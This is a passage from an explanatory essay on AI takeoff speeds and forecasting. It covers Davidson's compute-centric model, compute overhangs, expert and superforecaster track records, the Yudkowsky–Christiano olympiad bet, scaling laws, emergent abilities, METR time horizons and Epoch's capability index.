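The formula also supports Christiano's argument that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. By the time AI does half the work, research is already twice as fast, and people should notice. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear reactor, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly equal but lead to completely different results. They disagreed about how long the mediocre stage would last, and the formula cannot settle that because it does not include time. A rise in *f* from 50% to 99% would give a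 long warning if it took five years, but hardly any if it took a month.

Several assumptions make the speed-up look larger than it would be. Automating 99% of research makes it 100 times as fast only if AI does its share instantly, people can move to the remaining tasks, and automation creates no new tasks that only people can do. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, research speeds up about 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the gain in yearly progress shrinks over time.

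The most doubtful assumption is that research consists entirely of work that can be automated. Much of it is waiting for training runs and experiments to finish, and these need computing power. If a fifth of a project's time is waiting that greater intelligence can't shorten, automating everything else makes the project at most five times faster. An AI with better judgement might need fewer experiments, but it would still need some.

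Bottlenecks can also slow research less than the formula implies. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), treats 1/(1 − *f*) as the minimum speed-up from automation. AI can do far more of the automated work than people did, and some of the extra work makes up for scarce human labour. For example, a laboratory with unlimited analysis could choose its expensive experiments more carefully. Given Davidson's best guess about how well one kind of work can replace another, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*)³. Automating half of research would then make it 2 to 8 times faster, and automating three quarters would make it 4 to 64 times faster.

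Davidson admits that the evidence for this guess is only weakly relevant. He also assumes that physical equipment does a fixed share of the work, which caps the total effect. His "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI, with no additional equipment, would make hardware research about 100 times faster and raise world output about sixfold. If that is roughly right, research could speed up far more than the economy grows.

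### Davidson's compute-centred model

Davidson put these effects into a simulation of the AI industry. He measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. His definition covers the approach to human-level AI, which Bostrom's leaves out.

The calculation divides a distance by a speed, both based on "effective compute", which is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that training an AI for all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one for 20% of them, but he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He had only loose evidence for the size of this gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing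 the gap would take roughly two more improvements of that size. The effect of brain size on human intelligence suggests a much smaller gap.

Money, better chips and better algorithms together increase effective compute about threefold each year, so crossing the gap would take about eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment raises this to twelve. Including AI's contributions to research and economic growth lowers it to five. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs and got a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. Once the gap is crossed, reaching superintelligence would probably take less than another year, because there would be enough copies of the AI to multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

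Davidson's short takeoff comes from steep but continuous progress. He gave only about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity around the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at once. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a similarly short time for a different part of the transition. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the group estimates that it would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from the full automation of software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

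In Davidson's model, whether gradual progress also arrives early depends on what is held fixed. If the effective compute needed for human-level AI is fixed, a wider gap between that amount and the amount needed for useful weaker AI means that useful AI appears earlier and helps with research for longer, so human-level AI arrives sooner. Davidson estimated that this help brought human-level AI forward by about six years. This is a better version of Christiano's claim because it holds fixed the difficulty of building human-level AI instead of the date it arrives, which avoids Yudkowsky's objection.

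The difficulty of building human-level AI is itself uncertain. If it is easier to build, it comes sooner and takeoff is also shorter. One reason is that the increase in computation needed during takeoff cannot be larger than the total increase still needed to reach human-level AI. Another is that the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so developers could scale it up quickly. When the median requirement was about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, the model's median date for human-level AI was 2043 and its median takeoff was 2.9 years. When the requirement was about 10^31 operations, the date was 2034 and takeoff was 1.7 years. These forecasts date from 2023, but the relationship between difficulty and takeoff length does not depend on the specific dates.

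We can't tell whether takeoff will be long or short just from the fact that AI is coming early. Early AI points to a longer takeoff if weaker systems have been helping to build it, and to a shorter one if it is early because the whole problem was easier than people thought.

Forecasts of when AI will fully automate coding depend on how much it speeds up research before then. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because it assumes a smaller early speedup. The date also depends on whether growth in AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, accelerates over time. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the single parameter that controls this could move the AI Futures Model's date from 2028 to 2049.

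### Unused computing power

Hardware gives a separate reason to expect early AI to be gradual. Altman wrote that takeoff would probably be slower if AI came soon, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is existing computing power that developers are not yet using for AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops the argument, though its writers do not fully accept it. If AI arrives while developers are already using most of the chips they can get, they can scale it up only as fast as new chips become available. If it arrives later, there may be a large stock of unused computing power, for instance because of a new computing technology, a sudden inflow of capital or a moratorium on large training runs.

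Suppose the supply of chips triples every year. Developers who use the new chips as they arrive can triple their computing power each year. Developers who have to wait three years can increase theirs by a factor of 27 at once. In this example, using chips promptly makes AI arrive earlier and progress more gradually.

The argument depends on chips continuing to accumulate while nobody uses them for AI. That is less likely if manufacturers build the chips mainly for AI companies, since a long pause would then also reduce production. A reader of the essay objected that takeoff speed is mostly a property of the technology and that companies cannot choose a slow takeoff. The argument also covers only hardware. A much better algorithm would immediately make every existing chip more useful, and the jump would be larger the more chips there were.

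Davidson's result seems to contradict Altman's argument because the two compare different things. Altman takes the difficulty of building AI as given and asks what happens if developers build it later. Davidson asks what happens if AI turns out to be easier to build. In his model, it then arrives before developers have committed much of the world's computing power to it, which leaves more room to scale up quickly. An early date therefore favours a gradual takeoff only if developers are already using most of the chips available to them.

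### Which claims fit together

AI can arrive early and progress smoothly, and the two support each other if weak AI is useful for research. Takeoff can be short even when progress is smooth, as both the growth equation and Davidson's model show. AI can also arrive early and take off sharply, if the problem turns out to be easy or somebody finds a missing idea.

In Davidson's model, for a given difficulty of human-level AI, a sharper takeoff cannot come earlier, because weaker systems give less help along the way. He also finds it hard to reconcile three claims: that AI will have a huge economic effect before it reaches human level, that human-level AI does not need extremely large training runs, and that decades will pass between that economic effect and human-level AI. Huge profits would attract huge investment, and AI would speed up its own development, so the gap would probably be less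 than ten years.

By Christiano's test, anyone who expects world output to go almost immediately from today's growth rate to doubling within a year is predicting a fast takeoff, however smoothly the models improve.

The threshold model has a similar limit. It assumes that AI contributes almost nothing to AI research until it crosses the threshold, so the quick progress before then must have another explanation, such as heavy spending on chips or a problem that was easier than expected.

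## What forecasts and bets show about speed

Whether AI came early depends on which forecast is used for comparison. In 2009, some well-informed people thought human-level AI might be thousands of years away, while a few others expected it before 2030. Most forecasts fall between these, and the longest record of them comes from surveys of researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led four of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the organization's *FAQ*.

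### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT came out, Alexander graded their median dates and found six too early and six too late. By his grading, their date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right. Their one bad miss was the video game Angry Birds. AI still hadn't beaten the best human players, though the researchers had been 90% sure it would by then.

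Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group of researchers in the summer of 2022, and this time all the wrong forecasts were too late. Nine milestones came earlier than the median date, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened before the survey. A poker program beat a World Series champion in 2019, but the median answer in 2022 was that this would take until 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

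Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a comfortable number of years from the present instead of estimating a date. If a problem sounds hard but not hopeless, "about six years" seems like a reasonable answer in any year, though it looks prescient if given in 2016 and foolish if given in 2022. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, so the researchers were about halfway between predicting a fixed date and predicting a fixed distance from the present.

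Their answers about human-level AI depended heavily on the wording. In 2016 the median date was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 when Grace asked about machines that could take over every occupation. A year after ChatGPT, AI Impacts reported that 2,778 researchers gave dates between one and five decades earlier than in 2022, depending on the question. The date for doing every task was now 2047, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the two wordings still produced answers more than 69 years apart. This makes it hard to say how many years ahead of the experts' forecast AI is. Still, the median answer to the question about tasks put human-level AI decades away rather than centuries. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had found that the median respondent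 gave it an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050.

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to compare with results. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems good enough for the top journals in 2066, and in 2022 the median was 2037. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 2016 forecast was about forty years too late, the 2022 forecast about eleven, and the 2024 forecast about twenty-eight.

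### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd's October 2026 review covers a shorter period with more precise questions. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 339 experts for the panel to answer monthly questions (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answered many of the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

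Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people with a very different outlook. Most were early in their careers and had some experience in AI, and they made their forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year ahead. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | The 421 | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
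| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | The 421 | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | The 421 | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
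| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | The 421 | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made his FrontierMath forecast after the 421 forecasters made theirs, and for a later date, but he expected a lower score. He was also more optimistic than most of the panel. He expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close to that score more than three years early.

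Todd blames two mistakes. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster one would last. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady logarithmic trend, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who expects another two-point gain will predict 12% instead of 20%.

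Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. The group's forecasts fell furthest below the actual result on Cybench, where many of those who explained their forecasts had reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed rather than extrapolating past scores.

The forecasts in the table were mostly off by months or a few years, while the surveys were off by decades. Forecasters did much better when they could extrapolate a measured quantity. Even specialists had little basis for predicting when AI would first do something. Todd, for example, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

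Todd ranks superforecasters below AI experts, but earlier evidence shows a smaller difference. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions from 2022 and found the two groups about equally accurate, though many of the questions were about climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

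Company leaders were the only group that mostly expected progress too soon. Events they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Leaders have an interest in optimistic forecasts, but they also see their companies' unreleased models, which outside forecasters cannot.

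Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right, so not every expectation was too low.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes faster progress than nearly all of these forecasts. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The project also gave figures for earlier dates, so readers can check the early part of the scenario.

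Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own group's scenario in February. They scored the pace of each quantity, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. The aggregate was about 0.65, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, more data had raised the aggregate to about 0.75, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it between 0.7 and 0.9. Part of the shortfall depends on the averaging method, since the February figure gave each category of prediction equal weight, while a plain average of the individual predictions was 0.75.

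The scenario underestimated AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was slightly higher than predicted, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario. But AI's software skills improved more slowly than the group had expected. The best score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% they had predicted. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025, so the speed-up it estimated for the end of that year was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning.

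At a pace of 0.65, each month of the scenario takes about a month and a half. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated. A pace of 0.75 would give roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected the true dates to be somewhat later, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. By November they had become more worried, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

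*AI 2027* overestimated the speed of progress, but by much less than most other forecasts underestimated it. The scenario described the course its writers thought most likely, though their median dates were later. The graded predictions are all about 2025, so their accuracy does not show that the scenario's rapid takeoff will follow.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to find one AI event on which their probabilities differed. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for high-school students with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano first guessed below 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

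Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the competition, work under its time limits, and win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. An existing public challenge also required the developers to release the AI openly beforehand. Yudkowsky refused to bet on an open release and predicted only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6, in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

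No money was at stake. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", a factor of two, because he had given that outcome 16% and Christiano had given it 8%. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much on this kind of question. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of 1.095. Christiano first described the stakes as changes in how much weight each man's opinion should get, then withdrew this as a recommendation because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

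In a later comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano apparently clarified how he would settle the bet. He would accept a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems, not counting partial credit. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal system, and it could make many attempts but had to choose one to submit.

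That July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that Google DeepMind's Gemini solved the same five problems and also scored 35. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered and that the olympiad certified its result. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

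Yudkowsky won because his forecast was less wrong than Christiano's, but both men had thought gold unlikely, and other people had thought it more likely than either did. One reader of Christiano's post gave it a 30% chance, which beats Yudkowsky's forecast by 0.9 bits, nearly the margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another reader had just bet against gold on the prediction market, lowering the price from 58% to 40%. Some specialists did much worse. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, recalled in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that in 2021 he had predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025, and had thought everyone else too optimistic.

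The result also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. With a slightly harder fifth problem, the same systems might have missed gold. Christiano had expected that an AI would probably get at least one easy set of problems in four attempts, so he considered gold twice as likely as solving the hardest problem.

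He had also written down in advance how the result would change his forecasts. If an AI won gold, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. If it won in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, both would rise by less. The 2025 result roughly matched this second case.

The change for timelines makes sense, but the one for takeoff is harder to justify. Going from 30% to 50% takes 2.3-to-1 evidence, slightly stronger than the bet provides. Christiano reasoned that a gold medal would suggest takeoff depends more on engineering effort and what people choose to work on than on steady scaling. He was thinking of theorem proving as a field with little investment. The winning systems were language models from two of the biggest AI developers, so they fit his picture of a well-funded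 industry better than he had expected. He had also written that the bet provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields.

One bit is weak evidence. Someone who began with odds of ten to one against Yudkowsky's general view would need four independent wins of this size to favour it. The five uneventful questions in Christiano's earlier example would have moved the odds by a factor of 2.4 in his favour, more than cancelling the olympiad result.

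### Who deserves credit for the speed

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was a sceptic who was wrong about timing. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and it might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, he admits that he should have taken more seriously the possibility that it would arrive early. He thought he was being radically uncertain, but he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change.

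Aaronson would have made a better forecast if he had taken his uncertainty in the exponent literally. Spreading his belief evenly across the powers of ten from 10 years to 10,000 years would have put a third of it between 10 and 100 years, and about 10% between 10 and 20 years. In 2009, a one in ten chance of human-level AI by 2029 would have been a good forecast, and an alarming one. His mistake was to treat his uncertainty as a reason to expect nothing much. He deserves credit for changing his mind during the pandemic, when he saw what language models could do. He then took a position at OpenAI.

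The people with the best claim to have predicted when human-level AI would arrive started from trends in computing. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued decades ago that AI mainly lacked computing power, and that cheaper computers would bring human-level AI in the first half of this century. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had a median date of 2028 in about 2008 and has stayed close to it since. Both gave dates soon enough that they could be proved wrong, and computing power has been a large part of the reason for AI's progress.

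These forecasts still warrant caution. Legg's date has not arrived, and we remember these two forecasters partly because they did well. To get a date from a computing trend, a forecaster must also guess how much computation human-level AI needs, and in Davidson's model a different guess moved the median date by nine years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also foresaw much of what happened, but Aaronson distrusted him because dates like 2045 for the singularity seemed absurdly precise. In a comment on Aaronson's essay, the AI researcher Peter Norvig said Kurzweil's reasoning often seemed to him little more than drawing exponential curves, but acknowledged that Kurzweil's record was better than his own.

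Fast-takeoff writers have a weaker claim. Yudkowsky was right in 2009 to disbelieve Aaronson's estimate of "thousands of years", and he took the possibility of AI within a lifetime seriously when many academics ridiculed it. That counts in his favour against Aaronson, but much less against the researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, because their median date was also within the lifetime of most people then alive. His early predictions of the date were wrong, and by 2013 he thought it was probably unknowable. Since then, the olympiad result has provided one bit of evidence in his favour.

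Other people who expect a short takeoff deserve more credit because they published numerical forecasts. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, which is within the two years Yudkowsky once allowed. The accuracy of *AI 2027* shows that someone can expect a fast takeoff and still forecast the years before it well. Kokotajlo and his colleagues made its forecasts by extrapolating computing power, revenue and benchmark scores.

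Yudkowsky's own theory gave little reason to watch those trends. Aaronson points out that Yudkowsky did not expect great advances from just scaling up neural networks and seemed to think somebody would discover a revolutionary key to AI. A reader who took Yudkowsky's warnings seriously in 2009 would have been right to prepare for powerful AI within a few decades, but would probably have watched for a small team with a brilliant idea and overlooked the large companies buying chips.

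## What capability measurements show about smoothness

Progress can be faster than forecast whether it comes as a steep climb or a sudden jump, so the forecasting record doesn't show how smooth it was. The first evidence for smoothness is the regular fall in language models' prediction error.

### Scaling laws

Researchers call this error the loss, and calculate it from the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. In the usual units, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right word a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls as a power of *C*, the computing power that goes into training:

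loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 0.89. A loss of 2, for example, would fall to 1.78, raising the typical probability of the right word from 14% to 17%. DeepMind researchers later added a floor to the formula, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but the curve stayed smooth. Developers still track the loss. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its models' perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, had improved over time, and proposed using perplexity to pace AI development.

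An average can hide a sudden change in one of its parts. Suppose one word in 10,000 depends on multiplying large numbers, and a model abruptly learns to multiply, so that its loss on those words drops from 5 to 0. Its average loss falls by only 0.0005, too little to notice on the curve.

A steady gain in skill can also look like a jump. This can happen when a task has many steps, the model must get every one right, and its chance of success is the same at each step.

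| Success on each step | Five-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

When success on each step of a fifty-step task rises from 90% to 99%, success on the whole task rises from about 0.5% to 61%. Someone who tested only the whole task would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Yudkowsky's comparison of GPT-3 to a car that handles 99% of situations relies on similar arithmetic. A car with a 99% chance of handling each situation would complete a drive involving 500 situations less than 1% of the time.

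### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues described many apparent jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then the scores rose sharply.

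Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that emergent abilities usually seem sudden because of how they are scored. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right string of digits, the jump became a steady improvement. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

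This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter because people usually need the whole answer, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Forecasters who track partial credit can see an ability coming while the ordinary score is still near zero.

Later work supports a mixed view. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared about a hundred public models in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) and found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow smooth S-shaped curves that researchers can predict from weaker models alone. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, found that on some tests models do no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. So some thresholds seem to be real. Loss falls predictably, but developers can't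 use it to predict a threshold they have never seen a model cross.

All these studies compare models of different sizes. A jump in ability between two sizes happens suddenly in time only if developers skip the sizes in between, as OpenAI did when it went from GPT-2 to a model a hundred times bigger. The studies also measure single skills, whereas a sharp takeoff would need many skills to improve together. Measures that cover many tasks are a better test of whether that happens.

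### Time horizons

The best-known broad measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at around 50 minutes.

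A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the AI usually needs much less time. The AI doesn't necessarily have even odds on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

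The compounding table suggests why horizons might grow exponentially. If each step fails with a small probability *ε*, the AI has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/*ε* steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. This model is too simple, because it implies that the horizon at 80% success should be about a third as long as the horizon at 50%, and the 2025 paper found it was roughly a fifth as long. But it shows how a steady decline in errors can make the horizon double steadily, without the AI suddenly acquiring the ability to do long tasks.

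The growth has been exponential, though the rate depends on the period and the tasks. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

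| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019–2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Revision, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Revision, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Revision, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update, November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The pace clearly rose after 2023, but the table can't show whether it has changed since, because METR changed the tasks. The January revision alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

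Part of the apparent acceleration may come from how time horizons are measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, so raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in early 2025, so the best models passed through this easier range in the same years that growth seemed to speed up.

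METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. That was more than five times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, or a doubling about every 113 days. The easy stretch can't explain this growth, because the gains came on tasks where Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with length.

The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend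 would be wrong too, but this possible bias remains untested.

### Looking for a jump in the horizons

In 2025 developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4, which was a fair test of the gradualist view. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably good arguments that this would produce very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Growth was maybe 50% faster than the historical rate, and there were no very large jumps.

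A better candidate for a jump came in February 2026. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. At the pace METR had measured since 2024, the horizon would have reached nine to ten hours by then. Opus 4.6 was therefore about one month ahead of the trend on AI Impacts' scale.

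But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 66 hours it would have been about eight months ahead. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and it had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. By May it was warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The horizons rule out a jump of several years' progress, at least up to early 2026, but a jump of several months' progress could easily have gone undetected.

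### What reasoning models changed

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, so it doesn't run out of hard tasks as quickly as a single benchmark does. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. In its similar index for mathematics, a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI sets the scale of the main index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

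| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The break came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models.

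Reasoning models brought both a jump in capability and faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted scores up to six months ahead. On three of the measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained them for.

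In September 2024 the two lines for the main index were 4.7 points apart, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. That is a discontinuity, but a small one compared with the ten years of progress that Davidson required for a substantial one. By June 2026 the trend for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the old line would have been, with about 5 points due to the initial jump and 13 to the steeper slope. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also counts sudden changes in the rate of progress as discontinuities, and under that definition this would be a clear break.

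Even so, the date and shape of the break are uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the index from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October 2024. Several curves that bend steadily upwards also predicted the scores well. So the index doesn't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating, and continued acceleration is what recursive self-improvement would look like in its early stages.

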